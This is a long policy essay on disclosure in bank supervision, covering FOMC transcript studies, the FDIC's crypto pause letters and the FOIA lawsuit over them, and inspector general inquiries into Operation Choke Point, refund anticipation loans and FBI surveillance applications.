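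One of the study's dollar figures looks wrong. In the year after First Republic Bank failed in May 2023, small banks borrowed an average of $1.3 billion a day at 13 basis points above the window's rate, which the researchers estimate cost nearly $500 million extra. But 13 basis points a year on $1.3 billion is about $1.7 million. The researchers seem to have charged the full annual rate every day.

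The study also assumes that window loans and federal funds loans are close substitutes, although only the window requires collateral. Hal Scott, of the Committee on Capital Markets Regulation, a research group, objects that banks now lend each other only $2 billion to $4 billion a day in the federal funds market, against more than $100 billion before 2008. The few small banks that avoided the window may not be typical of the rest. The study cannot isolate the effect of the two-year rule, because the rule applied throughout the period. Banks might equally have avoided the window because they feared their supervisors' opinion or the label of "bailout recipient".

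The delayed records have corrected at least one false impression. In spring 2023 the weekly totals showed record borrowing, which looked like weakness across the whole industry. The names, released in 2025, showed that First Republic accounted for most of the borrowing, the ABA Banking Journal reported. Without First Republic, borrowing had returned to its historical average within three weeks of Silicon Valley Bank's failure. Naming First Republic in April 2023 would have reassured other banks' depositors, but very possibly made First Republic fail sooner. By 2025 the bank no longer existed, so the disclosure could not hurt it.

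### Supervisors with an audience

Publication may also change what supervisors do. In *Observing Enforcement*, Kleymenova and Tomy (2022) compared bank regulators' formal orders before and after the 1989 law. Because the earlier orders had been secret, the researchers identified them from public documents recording that they had ended, according to the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business.

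Once the law made orders public, regulators issued more of them and intervened sooner. They also relied more on signals that outsiders could observe, and their orders became longer and more complex, with more boilerplate. The law seems to have reduced leniency, but it may also have led regulators to use less judgement. The main reason for having examiners is that they can see trouble before it appears in a bank's accounts, but regulators who expect to defend their orders in public may prefer to wait until it does.

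The timing makes the effect of disclosure hard to isolate, because the same law also gave regulators stronger enforcement powers, and the savings-and-loan crisis, a wave of failures among mortgage lenders, gave them more to enforce. *Observing Enforcement* considers the crisis and competition as rival explanations. Its best evidence that publicity mattered is that regulators intervened sooner and more often in counties where more people read newspapers. A national crisis would not obviously produce that pattern, although those counties also differ from others in wealth and in the kind of banks they have.

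These results bear on a proposal by William Dudley, the former New York Fed president who commissioned David Beim's report. *If Only We Knew the Problems Facing America's Banks* (2024), an Advisor Perspectives reprint of his Bloomberg column, proposes disclosing the most serious supervisory findings, including those that are costly to fix, and agreements that restrict a bank's expansion. Shareholders would then press managers to respond. *Dudley Pushes Transparency in Bank Regulation* (2024), published by Future of Capitalism, reports his worry that immediate disclosure might make supervisors hesitate to criticise a bank for fear of driving away its depositors. Regulators did not hesitate to issue formal orders after 1989. However, a formal order is a last resort, and an examiner might feel freer to hold back an early warning.

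### Rate-setters on the record

The best study of candour compares how members of the Federal Open Market Committee spoke before and after October 1993, when the discovery of transcripts of their meetings led to a rule that they be released after five years. Until then, members had believed that the staff erased the tapes. Alan Greenspan, the chairman, had warned Congress that publicity would reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

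In *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018) tried to separate two possible effects of transparency on committee members. "Discipline" means that members prepare better because outsiders will judge their work, and "conformity" means that they avoid standing out in case they prove wrong. To measure both, the researchers used software that sorts words into topics by how often they appear together, then estimates how much of each statement deals with each topic.

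Meetings became more scripted, more quantitative and less interactive after 1993. But the economy had changed too, so the researchers also compared new members with veterans, on the theory that people who have yet to make their reputations care more about what outsiders think. If new members' use of figures rose by ten points and veterans' by six, the researchers would attribute only the four-point difference to concern for reputation.

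Both effects appeared, but in different parts of the meeting. In the opening discussion of the economy, for which members prepare, new members used more figures and covered more topics than before, relative to veterans. In the later, more spontaneous policy debate, they interrupted less, kept to fewer topics and used less dissenting language. Hansen and colleagues then measured influence by whose topics other members took up. New members became more influential after 1993, particularly on Greenspan, which the researchers take as a sign that better preparation outweighed the loss of candour.

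That conclusion calls for some caution because the comparison assumes that nothing else after 1993 affected new members differently from veterans, and because a member can influence what colleagues discuss without improving the decision they reach. The study provides stronger evidence that publication still mattered to the speakers even with a five-year delay.

Officials can also move their disagreements elsewhere. The committee consists of governors, who work together in Washington, and the presidents of regional Reserve Banks. Calomiris (2020) gives counts of their dissenting votes, from which readers can calculate yearly averages.

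| Members | Dissents a year, 1957 to 1993 | Dissents a year, 1994 to 2013 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Governors | 5.5 | 0.2 |
| Reserve Bank presidents | 4.6 | 3.6 |

Calomiris argues that governors now settle embarrassing disagreements before the meeting. Publishing the transcripts can't fully explain the change, because the committee was already publishing its votes, and the presidents kept dissenting under the same new rule. Still, the governors, who could most easily talk privately, almost stopped disagreeing on the record. Bank examiners also have many chances to talk privately, so disclosure might push their disagreements off the record too.

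### From loans and orders to supervisory letters

A formal order is much more alarming than a typical supervisory letter. Of the 2,398 formal actions that the FDIC took on soundness grounds between 1980 and 1995, 89% were against banks with one of the two worst ratings, according to figures that Jordan and colleagues cite. Supervisors also issue matters requiring attention to sound banks. Suppose 50 of 1,000 banks are weak, and all 50 have an open matter, as do 570 of the 950 sound banks. Learning only that a bank has an open matter would raise the chance that it is weak from 5% to about 8%. If shares fell only 5% on news of a formal order, most single letters would probably lower them by less.

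The contents of a letter, or a count of letters, could be far more revealing. Depositors would have been alarmed, with good reason, to learn in January 2023 that Silicon Valley Bank had thirty-one open findings. For criticism of a bank's finances, the evidence favours publishing after a delay, preferably once the bank has fixed the problem. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Let the Light Shine on Bank Supervisors' Examination Ratings* (2024) argues for disclosing parts of examination ratings, so that investors can price risk and outsiders can judge whether examinations are timely. That might work in calm times for a bank whose deposits are mostly insured, but it is risky for one like Silicon Valley Bank.

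When an examiner asks a bank to drop a customer, publication mainly puts the customer at risk. Other banks that read about the FDIC's doubts about a payday lender might close its accounts too, and none of the studies above measures that harm.

Committee members debating interest rates lose something when they stop thinking aloud in front of colleagues. An examiner pressing a bank is in a different position, because when an official asks a private firm to change its conduct, more preparation and less improvisation are mostly improvements. But examiners also have exploratory conversations with bank staff about what might be going wrong, and those resemble the spontaneous part of a committee meeting. A release rule could cover requests and leave exploratory talk confidential.

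Rate-setters are also public figures whose names appear beside their words. An examiner whose agency published her letters without her name might care a great deal about her director's immediate reaction but not about what readers thought two years later. If the agency did publish names, the results for new committee members suggest that junior examiners would react most. They might prepare their cases better but also become more reluctant to contradict their superiors, a reluctance Beim had already found to be a problem in 2009.

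Publicity also encourages regulators to do what the public likes. Regulators who acted sooner where more people read newspapers were presumably responding to readers who wanted them to be tough on failing banks. Many readers would also have approved of an examiner who told a bank to stop serving payday lenders. Publication is therefore likely to be a better check on leniency than on pressure to drop unpopular customers. Those customers would need a court or an inspector general to act on what the records showed.

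## How the FDIC's crypto pause letters became public

The public could not read any of the FDIC's pause letters until December 2024, after an inspector general and a court had both acted. The agency sent 25 letters to 24 banks between March 2022 and May 2023, by its own count. Each concerned crypto assets, which are digital tokens such as Bitcoin. Many of the banks wanted to let customers trade these assets through the bank's own app.

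### Requests without an end date

A letter the FDIC sent to a bank on 21 October 2022, and later released, shows how a pause worked. The bank had described its plan for Bitcoin trading to the FDIC in May 2021 and answered follow-up requests in April and June 2022. On 6 October the FDIC sent another list of questions, and five days later it began an examination. In the letter, the FDIC asked the bank's board not to offer the service until the review was complete. It gave no completion date and no standard for the bank to meet, and it reminded the board that the letter was confidential.

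Other requests were broader or milder. A tally on LexBlog includes seven letters in which the FDIC asked a bank to hold back one activity until further notice, six in which it wanted more information before a launch, and two in which it asked the bank to pause all crypto activity. Banking Dive reported that the FDIC promised in one of the broadest letters to notify every bank it supervised once it had settled its expectations.

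Even small sums could prompt a letter. In October 2022 the FDIC wrote to a bank that had swapped less than $25,000 of crypto for digital collectibles and asked it to buy no more of either, according to the *Testimony of Paul Grewal* (2025). Grewal, the chief legal officer of Coinbase, the largest publicly traded crypto company in the United States, testified before a House subcommittee.

The exchanges could also last for months. On 30 June 2022 the FDIC asked one bank not to expand its Bitcoin service. It requested information in September, the bank replied at the end of October, and in December the FDIC asked whether the reply was complete. By January 2023 the bank had suspended the service.

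### The inspector general's evaluation

From June 2022 to June 2023, the FDIC's inspector general examined whether the agency had a workable strategy for crypto risks. The evaluators interviewed officials, read the pause letters and the minutes of an internal working group, and studied the files of nine banks. They published *FDIC Strategies Related to Crypto-Asset Risks* (2023) on 17 October 2023.

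The FDIC's inspector general found that the agency had listed many risks but had not finished assessing how serious any of them were. In April 2022, the FDIC had publicly asked banks to report their crypto plans and promised "timely" feedback, but it set no deadline for that feedback and never defined what would end a review. When one bank asked for approval of its plans, the FDIC replied that its procedure "does not provide for the issuance of an FDIC non-objection", but still asked the bank not to go ahead until it received feedback.

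The evaluators recommended that the FDIC set a plan with dates for assessing the risks. They also recommended that it set an expected time for answering banks and describe what marks the end of a review. The FDIC accepted both recommendations and promised to carry them out by 30 January 2024.

Doreen Eberley, the FDIC's head of supervision, wrote in the agency's response that most banks with pause letters had since stopped pursuing crypto. She said that where the FDIC had given no feedback, the bank had dropped its plans, changed them or not sent the information requested, or the proposal was complex and staff were still working on it. This is a partial answer at best, because a bank might well drop its plans after waiting a year for a reply.

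The evaluators did not investigate why the FDIC had sent the letters. They warned of a risk that the agency would "inadvertently" limit innovation, but Grewal later told Congress that they had criticised it for limiting innovation.

At the request of FDIC management, the published version also hid how many banks had received pause letters and how many of those banks had received an answer. The redactions are marked as falling under Exemption 8, the FOIA exemption for bank examination records. But a total alone could hardly have identified a bank, and in 2025 the FDIC itself published the number of banks that had received letters.

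The evaluation changed the FDIC's procedures. On 8 February 2024, nine days late, the agency amended an internal memorandum, *Procedures for Reviewing Notifications of Engagement in Crypto-Related Activities* (Eberley and Pearce, 2022). The amended memorandum required regional staff to set timeframes and tell a bank when its review was complete. The FDIC's answers to banks remained slow. *Response to Notification of Engagement in Crypto-Related Activities* (2024), an FDIC letter of 17 December 2024, answered a notice that a bank had sent 30 months earlier. A similar FDIC letter of 27 January 2025 came more than 32 months after the bank's notice. In February 2025, according to Grewal, the inspector general's website still listed unfinished work from the evaluation.

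### A lawsuit over redactions

In November 2023, History Associates, a research firm working for Coinbase, filed a FOIA request for the pause letters that the inspector general had described. The FDIC refused to release any part of them, and refused again on appeal. Grewal says it apparently refused without searching for the letters or considering whether it could release redacted copies.

History Associates sued in the federal district court in Washington on 27 June 2024, according to the docket that Coinbase publishes. In September Judge Ana Reyes ordered the FDIC to produce a list justifying what it was withholding. In November she ordered it to hand over redacted copies of 23 letters. These became public in a court filing on 6 December, as Orrick's *Lawsuit reveals crypto "Pause Letters" issued by FDIC* (2024) reported. The FDIC had blacked out so much that the letters were almost unreadable.

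The judge then read four of the letters in full. On 12 December she wrote that she was concerned about an apparent "lack of good-faith effort", and that the FDIC "cannot simply blanket redact everything that is not an article or preposition". She gave the agency until 3 January 2025 to redo the redactions and told it to be ready to defend each one to her in private.

The second attempt was much more readable. The FDIC still hid the names of banks and products, but outsiders could see what it had asked for. It also released two letters missing from the December batch. One, dated 5 May 2023, was a reply to a bank that planned to hold the reserves of another company's stablecoin, a token designed to keep a steady value. The FDIC told the bank not to proceed with any crypto activity until further notice. That letter is among the best evidence for the crypto industry's complaint that regulators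 were cutting it off from banks.

On 22 January the judge ordered the FDIC to produce any other pause letters by 7 February. Grewal told Congress that the judge had agreed the agency was reading the request too narrowly.

### New leadership and a settlement

By then the FDIC had a new acting chairman, Travis Hill, who had publicly criticised its approach to crypto in March 2024. On 5 February 2025, two days before the deadline, he released 175 documents. Of these, 64 concerned the 24 banks that had received pause letters and 111 concerned other banks, according to the FDIC's cover note to the 790-page file. Hill said that banks' requests had been "almost universally met with resistance", including months of silence, and that the vast majority of banks had stopped trying.

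The releases include staff notes of telephone calls, which are much like entries in a contact log. In May 2022 an FDIC official warned a bank that the agency might ask it to suspend its Bitcoin service while the agency considered the issues nationally, according to an AI-generated summary in FinReg Foundry's *Document Directory*. The service had handled 80 transactions worth $92,000 in total. Without the note, only the people on the call would have known about the warning.

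On 14 March 2025 the FDIC told History Associates' lawyers that its search was complete. It counted 185 documents totalling 752 pages. The February file was longer, so the FDIC evidently counted on a different basis. It had also removed some of its earlier redactions.

The new leadership still contested the case. In July 2025 the FDIC asked the judge to rule in its favour on the letters and to dismiss a second claim that History Associates had added. She heard both sides in November. In a filing of 6 February 2026 the FDIC agreed to pay $188,440 in legal fees and to stop defending its withholding of the letters, according to Deep News' *FDIC Settles FOIA Lawsuit, Releases Crypto Pause Letters After Legal Challenge*. Because the case settled, the judge apparently never ruled on how much of a pause letter Exemption 8 protects, and the next requester may have to argue the point again.

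The *2026 Chief FOIA Officer Report* describes two seminars that the FDIC held in 2025 for the staff who coordinate FOIA work across its divisions (Reed, 2026). The seminars covered Exemption 8, how to search properly, and how to judge whether a release would cause harm, much the same points on which the pause letter case had gone badly. Reed, the FDIC's general counsel, does not connect the training to the lawsuit.

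### Campaign or caution

Grewal calls the letters a secretive campaign to keep banks away from crypto. The open-ended requests to pause "all" crypto activity are the strongest support for this claim, since an examiner worried about one product would not need to stop the rest. In January 2023, when the FDIC had already sent at least 23 pause letters, it and the other federal supervisors said publicly that banks were "neither prohibited nor discouraged" from serving any type of customer. Grewal contrasts that statement with the letters.

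Most of the letters Grewal quotes concerned services the bank itself planned to offer, while the statement was about whom a bank could serve, so the contrast is less damning than it looks. The stablecoin letter of May 2023 is harder to reconcile with the statement, because a company wanted to deposit its reserves and the FDIC told the bank to wait.

The internal memorandum supports the more innocent reading. In it, Eberley and Pearce told staff that the notification procedure did not cover crypto companies' ordinary operating accounts, or loans to those companies that were not secured by crypto. They wrote it for colleagues and marked it non-public, so it was probably not for show. According to FinReg Foundry's summaries, FDIC staff also told banks in meetings in February and April 2022 that they were asking them only to check large cash deposits more carefully, not to drop crypto customers.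 Banking Dive likewise found no express order to drop crypto firms in the letters released in January 2025. The FDIC also knew of 96 banks that were involved or interested in crypto, about four times as many as received a pause letter.

The FDIC sent its first pause letters before the worst of the 2022 crypto crash, so the crash cannot explain those letters, though it soon gave the agency reason to worry. Bitcoin fell that year from over $47,000 to less than $17,000, and several large crypto firms went bankrupt, leaving some customers unable to withdraw their money. The crash does explain why some banks lost interest in crypto. One withdrew from a Bitcoin partnership in May 2022, citing volatile prices and "the evolving regulatory framework", as the FDIC noted in its reply. Both the FDIC's defenders and its critics could cite that bank, since the FDIC's own indecision was part of the regulatory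 framework.

The documents are stronger evidence of obstruction than of motive. Supervisors should question a bank before it starts selling a volatile new product, and many of the letters contain little more than such questions. Leaving the questions open for years is much harder to justify. When a supervisor refuses permission, the bank can ask for reasons and may be able to appeal, but an unfinished review gives it no decision to challenge. Officials might leave reviews unfinished to suppress an industry, or because they are nervous about being responsible for a decision. Comparing how long the FDIC took to review other new products of similar risk would help distinguish these motives, but the released files cover only crypto.

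### A thousand days

The earliest pause letter, to a bank that had joined a blockchain payment network, is dated 11 March 2022. The first batch of letters, heavily redacted, became public 1,001 days later.

| Date | What became public | Months since the first letter (rounded) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 17 October 2023 | The letters' existence, with a few quoted phrases | 19 |
| 6 December 2024 | 23 letters, mostly blacked out | 33 |
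| 3 January 2025 | 25 letters, largely readable | 34 |
| 5 February 2025 | 175 documents about these and other banks | 35 |
| 14 March 2025 | The last documents from the FDIC's search | 36 |

A rule requiring publication two years after signing would have served voters better than the lawsuit did. The 23 letters in the first batch appear to be in date order, and the last is dated 21 October 2022, so the rule would have made all of them public before the presidential election of 5 November 2024. The lawsuit made them public a month after the election.

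The evaluation's main contribution was to reveal that the letters existed. Coinbase could then request those specific documents, which made it hard for the FDIC to call the request vague or deny having them. The inspector general also found the most serious fault, the missing end date, without publishing any of the letters.

The lawsuit forced the FDIC to release the text of the letters. All 25 were public in readable form 17 days before the new president took office, so the new administration cannot take credit for their release. But the process took about 14 months from the first request, and it required a client able to pay lawyers long before it had any prospect of recovering the cost. A small firm that had lost its bank account would probably have given up after the first refusal.

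The change of leadership mainly added context. The judge's January order covered only further pause letters, but Hill also released the correspondence around them and the records of banks that had never received one. Without those documents, the public would know much less about the long silences. The FDIC under Hill also reversed the policy, and since 2025 banks have been free to start permitted crypto activities without prior FDIC approval, as Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor explains.

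### Disclosure by a successor

Hill's release is arguably a form of accountability. Voters replaced the government, the new government opened the old one's files, and officials who expect this have a reason to behave better. That prospect may even deter misconduct more than a lawsuit does, because a hostile successor can read everything and knows where to look.

But this check depends on the successor disagreeing with the policy. If the next chairman had shared his predecessor's caution, the 111 records about other banks would probably still be secret, though no less important to the public. A successor can also choose when to release records and how to present them. Hill's FDIC asked the judge to unseal a hearing transcript ahead of a Senate hearing, and she agreed but noted that her remarks in it were preliminary. The FDIC released the 175 documents the day before Grewal testified in the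 House, along with Hill's conclusions about them, although his review was still under way.

Hill had criticized the old policy, but he kept the banks' names redacted, and later that month the House Oversight Committee (2025) was still asking for unredacted copies of the letters. Members of the House Financial Services Committee (2025) asked him for a more lasting reform, in which the FDIC would put all its supervisory guidance in writing and publish it with limited redactions.

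The new leaders would show their openness more convincingly by releasing records of their own decisions. In his account of the year to March 2026, Reed highlights two sets of records that the FDIC posted because of public interest, ten on crypto supervision and six on the bank failures of March 2023. Nearly all concern decisions made before Hill took charge. If the FDIC is now too lenient about banks' crypto ventures, the evidence will be in correspondence from 2025 onwards. There may be less of that correspondence because banks no longer have to report their plans first, and outsiders may be unable to read it until there is another lawsuit or another hostile successor takes over.

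## What inspectors general can find and who can stop them

An inspector general (IG) audits and investigates an agency from within and reports to both its head and Congress. An IG can act without waiting for a lawsuit or for new leadership hostile to the old, and can by law read the agency's records, including confidential supervisory information. The FDIC IG's evaluators read the pause letters more than a year before the public did. But an IG can't publish most of this material or order anyone to act on it, and at many agencies the president can dismiss the IG.

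### From a request to a public report

IGs open inquiries on their own initiative, after a complaint, or at the request of the agency's head or members of Congress. In December 2014 the FDIC's chairman, Martin Gruenberg, asked his IG to examine the agency staff's role in Operation Choke Point, after a congressman complained about five officials. While doing so, the auditors came across similar pressure on three banks that offered refund anticipation loans, which let taxpayers borrow against an expected refund. They opened a second inquiry, which led to the FDIC Office of Inspector General's *Report of Inquiry into the FDIC’s Supervisory Approach to Refund Anticipation Loans* (2016).

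The investigators searched emails and examination files and interviewed 25 people. They sent the FDIC a draft on 21 January 2016 and met its staff on 10 February to hear factual objections. The FDIC replied in writing a week later. The inspector general issued the final report on 19 February with the reply attached, sent copies to the leaders of the House Financial Services Committee, and gave the FDIC 60 days to say what it would do.

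In March the FDIC Office of Inspector General publicly posted only the executive summary and the agency's responses, because the full report contained sensitive information. The House committee published the rest, with most names and all the ratings blacked out.

If an inspector general (IG) reports a "particularly serious or flagrant" problem to the head of the agency, the head must send the report to Congress within seven days. The head may add comments but not change the text. IGs also report to Congress every six months and list the recommendations that the agency has yet to carry out.

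### Missing powers and permitted vetoes

An inspector general cannot discipline staff, overturn a supervisory decision or prosecute anyone. Inspectors general can subpoena documents from companies, but most cannot compel testimony from people who have left the government. In 2015, according to the FDIC Office of Inspector General, the FDIC's former head of risk supervision did not respond to several interview requests, so the auditors worked without her account. This limit matters more when the events are older, because more of the witnesses will have retired.

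An agency head generally may not stop an inspector general's inquiry, but Congress made exceptions. The Treasury secretary can halt one to protect certain sensitive information, including criminal investigations, intelligence, and policy deliberations that could move markets. The secretary must give written reasons to the inspector general, who sends them to Congress within 30 days. The Federal Reserve's chair has a narrower power that still covers market-sensitive deliberations, while the FDIC's chairman has no such power.

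| | Federal Reserve | FDIC | Treasury (covers the OCC) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who appoints the IG | The Federal Reserve's chair | The president, with the Senate's consent | The president, with the Senate's consent |
| Who can remove the IG | Two-thirds of the Board of Governors | The president | The president |
| Can the agency's head halt an inquiry? | Yes, on narrow grounds | No | Yes, on broader grounds |
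| Source of money | Mainly the Board's own budget | Congress, from the deposit insurance fund | Congress |

The chair of the Federal Reserve appoints the inspector general (IG) who audits the agency. After Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, Senators Rick Scott, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, proposed having the president appoint the IG instead. Their proposal would give up one advantage of the existing arrangement, under which a president who wanted to remove the IG would need five of the seven governors to agree.

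Agencies can also obstruct an IG without a formal veto. Starting in 2010, the FBI withheld some records, including grand jury material, from the Justice Department's IG, arguing that other laws restricted access. The department's lawyers partly supported the FBI in 2015. Congress overruled them in 2016 with a law confirming that IGs may see all agency records unless a statute expressly limits their access.

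### The 2015 audit of Operation Choke Point

In October 2014, thirty-five members of Congress asked the FDIC's inspector general to investigate whether the agency had used Operation Choke Point to cut lawful businesses off from banking services. Two months later, the House Oversight Committee's *Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation’s (FDIC) Involvement in ‘Operation Choke Point’* (2014) accused senior FDIC officials of trying to do so.

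The auditors identified 130 banks with some connection to the disputed businesses and studied 23 of them. They interviewed 106 current and former FDIC staff and executives at 19 banks. The FDIC gave them more than 423,000 emails, too many to read, so they chose which to review.

The auditors largely cleared the FDIC of the main charge. It had not helped plan the Justice Department's operation, and two FDIC lawyers had spent about 50 hours on it between them. The auditors found no evidence that the FDIC had used its list of high-risk merchants to target banks. Executives said they had felt no pressure to drop gun dealers or tobacco sellers.

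Payday lenders were the exception. In October 2012 an examiner noticed an unusually large number of returned electronic payments at one bank, nearly all connected to a payday lender. Examiners visited in December and found reasonable controls against fraud, though they recommended improvements. The Chicago regional office decided to get the bank out of the business anyway. In February 2013 a supervisor told the bank's executives that his main concern was reputation, citing the lender's "F" rating from the Better Business Bureau. The regional office then wrote to the bank's board that activities related to payday lending were generally unacceptable.

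The state regulator did not object to the relationship, and a consultant hired by the bank found no significant risk. The bank gave in that June. The FDIC supervisor wrote to a colleague that they had succeeded through "moral persuasion", and that legally "we don't have much of a position, if any". The regional office's letter was enough to prove the pressure, and the email also proved that an official applying it doubted its legal basis.

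The auditors had more trouble establishing who wanted this done. The Chicago regional director said he believed officials in Washington did. He remembered a meeting in late 2010 or early 2011 at which a senior official told regional directors to make such banks submit exit plans. The official denied it. Three of the six regional directors thought headquarters expected them to discourage banks from helping payday lenders, and the other three did not.

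The audit reported both accounts of the meeting without deciding between them. It concluded that the five officials had followed a "widely-held understanding" of what the FDIC's leaders disliked, and had not pursued personal agendas. This clears the officials of the worst accusation, but a shared understanding is harder to investigate, because staff who already know what their superiors want don't need an order, and investigators may not find one.

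The FDIC accepted all three of the IG's recommendations. One was to define "moral suasion", the agency's term for informal persuasion, and provide remedies for its misuse. In December 2015 the FDIC removed the term from its guidance. This did not limit the practice, and two months later the IG said the practice needed more scrutiny.

After members of Congress complained again in 2018, the FDIC paid the law firm Davis Polk to review the audit. The firm's letter, *Review of the FDIC Supervisory Approach Toward Banks Servicing “High-Risk List” Merchants* (Wainstein, 2020), criticized the auditors for searching the emails with Outlook's ordinary search tool and noted that the payday lenders' lawsuit had produced relevant emails missing from the audit. The FDIC kept few written records of examiners' conversations with banks, so auditors would have needed tougher questioning than they normally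 use to uncover any pressure in those conversations.

The IG's staff met Wainstein twice but withheld the list of interviewees and the interview notes, citing confidentiality and their independence, so he could not tell how much the audit had missed. His criticism is strongest on the disputed meeting in 2010 or 2011, because the auditors could have tried harder to find out which official was right.

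### Reconstructing a threat

The IG's inquiry into refund anticipation loans was of a different kind, focused on what particular people had done. The loans were legal but expensive. In their reply to the draft, FDIC officials cited a GAO finding that annual rates could exceed 500%. In February 2008, after consumer groups complained, FDIC chairman Sheila Bair asked her staff why the agency allowed the loans. Over the next four years, the FDIC got its three remaining banks in the business to stop making them.

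Some of the pressure left little trace in the banks' official files. In mid-2008 an FDIC official told the head of a bank considering the loans that the chairman had a "heightened concern" about them. Within two weeks the bank had dropped the idea. The investigators learned of this from the official's email to colleagues.

The most serious episode took place over five days in February 2011, when an FDIC lawyer was negotiating with the lawyer for one of the three banks. On 10 February the FDIC lawyer wrote that if the bank signed an agreement to stop, "we can call off the dogs (for now)". The next morning he disclosed that a rival bank had settled. The settlement was not yet public, and the rival's parent company traded on Nasdaq. That afternoon he assured colleagues that he had not disclosed non-public information.

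On Monday 14 February he told the bank's directors that the FDIC would bring its full force against them, starting the next day, unless they agreed to stop making the loans. The directors left the room for about 20 minutes to talk to their lawyers, then came back and agreed.

The FDIC Office of Inspector General pieced this together from several kinds of evidence, none of which would have been enough alone.

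| Evidence | What it contributed |
| --- | --- |
| Archived emails | The lawyer's warnings, his disclosure about the rival bank and his later denial |
| A summary by someone at the meeting, kept in the FDIC's records system | The threat to the directors and their reply |
| Interviews | The lawyer's manner, and telephone calls to headquarters during the meeting |
| A retired official's handwritten notes | The FDIC's wider strategy on the loans |
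| An examiner's own copy of his draft report | The ratings and passages that his superiors had changed |

Interviews alone would have left the lawyer's exact words in doubt. More than four years later, two witnesses agreed that he had threatened the bank, but one remembered him saying that "bombs will drop", while the other thought he had spoken of "bombers in the air". The written summary was much more useful because memories fade, which is also why a contact log needs a short deadline.

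The archive also preserved a message in which an official sent a colleague an email chain containing his advice to insist on a formal order and told the colleague to delete it. Other messages showed that in 2009 staff had asked FDIC lawyers how to keep a plan to send undercover "mystery shoppers" to tax preparers from being disclosed under FOIA. The investigators found no evidence that the agency carried out the plan.

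Comparing drafts of examination reports revealed pressure inside the agency. At one bank, an examiner had written "Earnings are strong". The final version called them "currently favorable" but possibly unsustainable. The IG found that headquarters had pressed field staff to lower the ratings of two banks and had apparently decided on one downgrade before the examination began. FDIC policy required the agency to document the examiners' disagreement, but it did so only partially in one case and not at all in the other.

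A third bank at first refused to stop making the loans. On 15 February 2011 the FDIC sent about 400 examiners to inspect 250 tax preparers in 36 states who arranged the bank's loans. The IG concluded that the FDIC used this operation as leverage and made little other use of the results. The bank settled in December, agreeing to pay $900,000 and leave the business after the next tax season. Three business days later, the FDIC made the bank eligible to bid for failed banks, which the bank had long wanted. The IG thought the FDIC appeared to have traded this eligibility and better ratings for the bank's agreement to stop. The gun group's complaint against Maria Vullo alleged a similar exchange of leniency for obedience.

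Ordinary channels for complaints had failed. When the third bank wrote to Bair about the lawyer's conduct, managers sent her a reply that left out what several of them knew. An FDIC employee who attended the February meeting considered reporting it as a whistleblower, but thought a complaint would have no effect. The lawyer's superiors said they had reprimanded him orally. The IG found no written record of this, but found that he had received a $1,350 award later that year for other work, including planning the mass inspection.

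### The FDIC's reply and what followed

The FDIC's heads of supervision and legal affairs insisted their record justified the action. Examiners had criticised two of the banks' loan programmes since 2004. One bank had coached tax preparers on how to answer examiners, and had let outside firms move up to 4,300 Social Security recipients' accounts without their consent. The tax authorities had announced that from 2011 they would stop telling lenders whether a borrower's refund was likely to go towards other debts. The FDIC conceded that one employee had been "overly aggressive".

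Of the FDIC's arguments, the most awkward for the IG was that headquarters had followed the IG's own advice. In reviews of earlier bank failures, the IG had urged supervisors to act on weak management before it caused losses, and this was the FDIC's reason for lowering the ratings of banks that were still financially sound.

These points support supervising the loans strictly, but they don't justify the threats or the disclosure about the rival. The IG found in 2015 that the law allowed the FDIC to end an unsafe practice. The FDIC could have published a policy on the loans. It drafted one in 2010 but never finished it. The evidence of danger was also weaker than the FDIC claimed. The third bank budgeted for 2.50% of the loans to default in the 2011 season, but 1.41% did, and the FDIC's research staff provisionally concluded that the bank was measuring the risk properly.

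The IG wrote that the reply had not changed its overall view. In March 2016 the FDIC's board promised to review its use of persuasion, its channels for staff complaints and banks' rights of appeal. The board also hired outside lawyers to advise on possible disciplinary action. The IG referred the disclosure about the rival bank to the SEC and contacted the bar associations that license the lawyer.

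One consequence directly affected banks. In 2017 the FDIC changed its rules so that starting formal enforcement no longer affects an appeal already under way. In 2011 it had voided the third bank's appeal against its rating by starting formal enforcement. But the IG had no power to compensate the three banks, and his report came five years after the threats.

### When Justice Department lawyers are the subject

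In October 2014, thirty members of Congress asked the Justice Department's inspector general, Michael Horowitz, and its Office of Professional Responsibility to investigate Choke Point (Bolar, 2014, *Republican Lawmakers Demand Answers From Justice Department on Operation Choke Point*). Horowitz could not simply take the case, because the law reserves for that office, which reports to the attorney general, complaints about how the department's lawyers investigate, litigate or give advice.

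The Department of Justice Office of Professional Responsibility found no misconduct. It found evidence that some lawyers held negative views of payday lenders, but no evidence that they had abused their authority, according to a letter of 7 July 2015 reported by American Banker. The office wrote in its annual report that relatively few subpoenas concerned a particular kind of lawful business, and that the lawyers had specific evidence of consumer fraud in each case. It found no effort to make banks drop lawful customers.

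The office found professional misconduct in eight of the 20 full investigations it closed that year, but it ended the Choke Point case at the earlier, preliminary stage. Its public account of the case doesn't name the operation or the lawyers, and it lists the documents the office reviewed but mentions no interviews. Readers therefore have to trust an office under the attorney general to judge the attorney general's staff. The House passed bills in 2018 and 2019 to let the IG handle such complaints, but the Senate passed neither.

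### Sampling secret files

Complaints lead investigators to particular incidents, while sampling can show whether a problem is routine. The Justice Department's inspector general did both when examining FBI surveillance. To monitor someone in the United States as a suspected foreign agent, the FBI normally applies to a secret court that hears only the government's side. Since 2001, FBI rules have required agents to keep a file with a document supporting every factual claim in the application.

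In December 2019 Horowitz reported on four applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. His team had interviewed more than 100 witnesses and reviewed over a million documents. It found 17 significant errors or omissions, including the failure to disclose information that weakened the case against Page. It found no documentary or testimonial evidence that political bias had caused the FBI to open the investigation.

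That did not show whether the Page case was unusual. The IG's auditors then selected 29 other applications from eight field offices and compared the claims in them with the supporting files.

| Report | What the IG checked | What the IG found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| December 2019 | Four applications on Page | 17 significant errors or omissions |
| March 2020 | 29 other applications | Four files missing; apparent problems in all 25 of the others, averaging about 20 each |
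| September 2021 | The same 29 applications | More than 400 failures to follow the rules on supporting files |
| September 2021 | Records on more than 7,000 applications | About 180 files missing or incomplete |

The department and the FBI told the court about 209 errors in the 29 applications and considered only four of them material. But neither an outsider nor the person under surveillance could have checked any of the errors.

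The auditors chose the 25 files by judgement and found problems in all of them. If the sample had been random, they could have said with 95% confidence that at least 89% of applications had problems. That figure is only a guide here, but it would be surprising if they had happened to pick the only 25 applications with problems.

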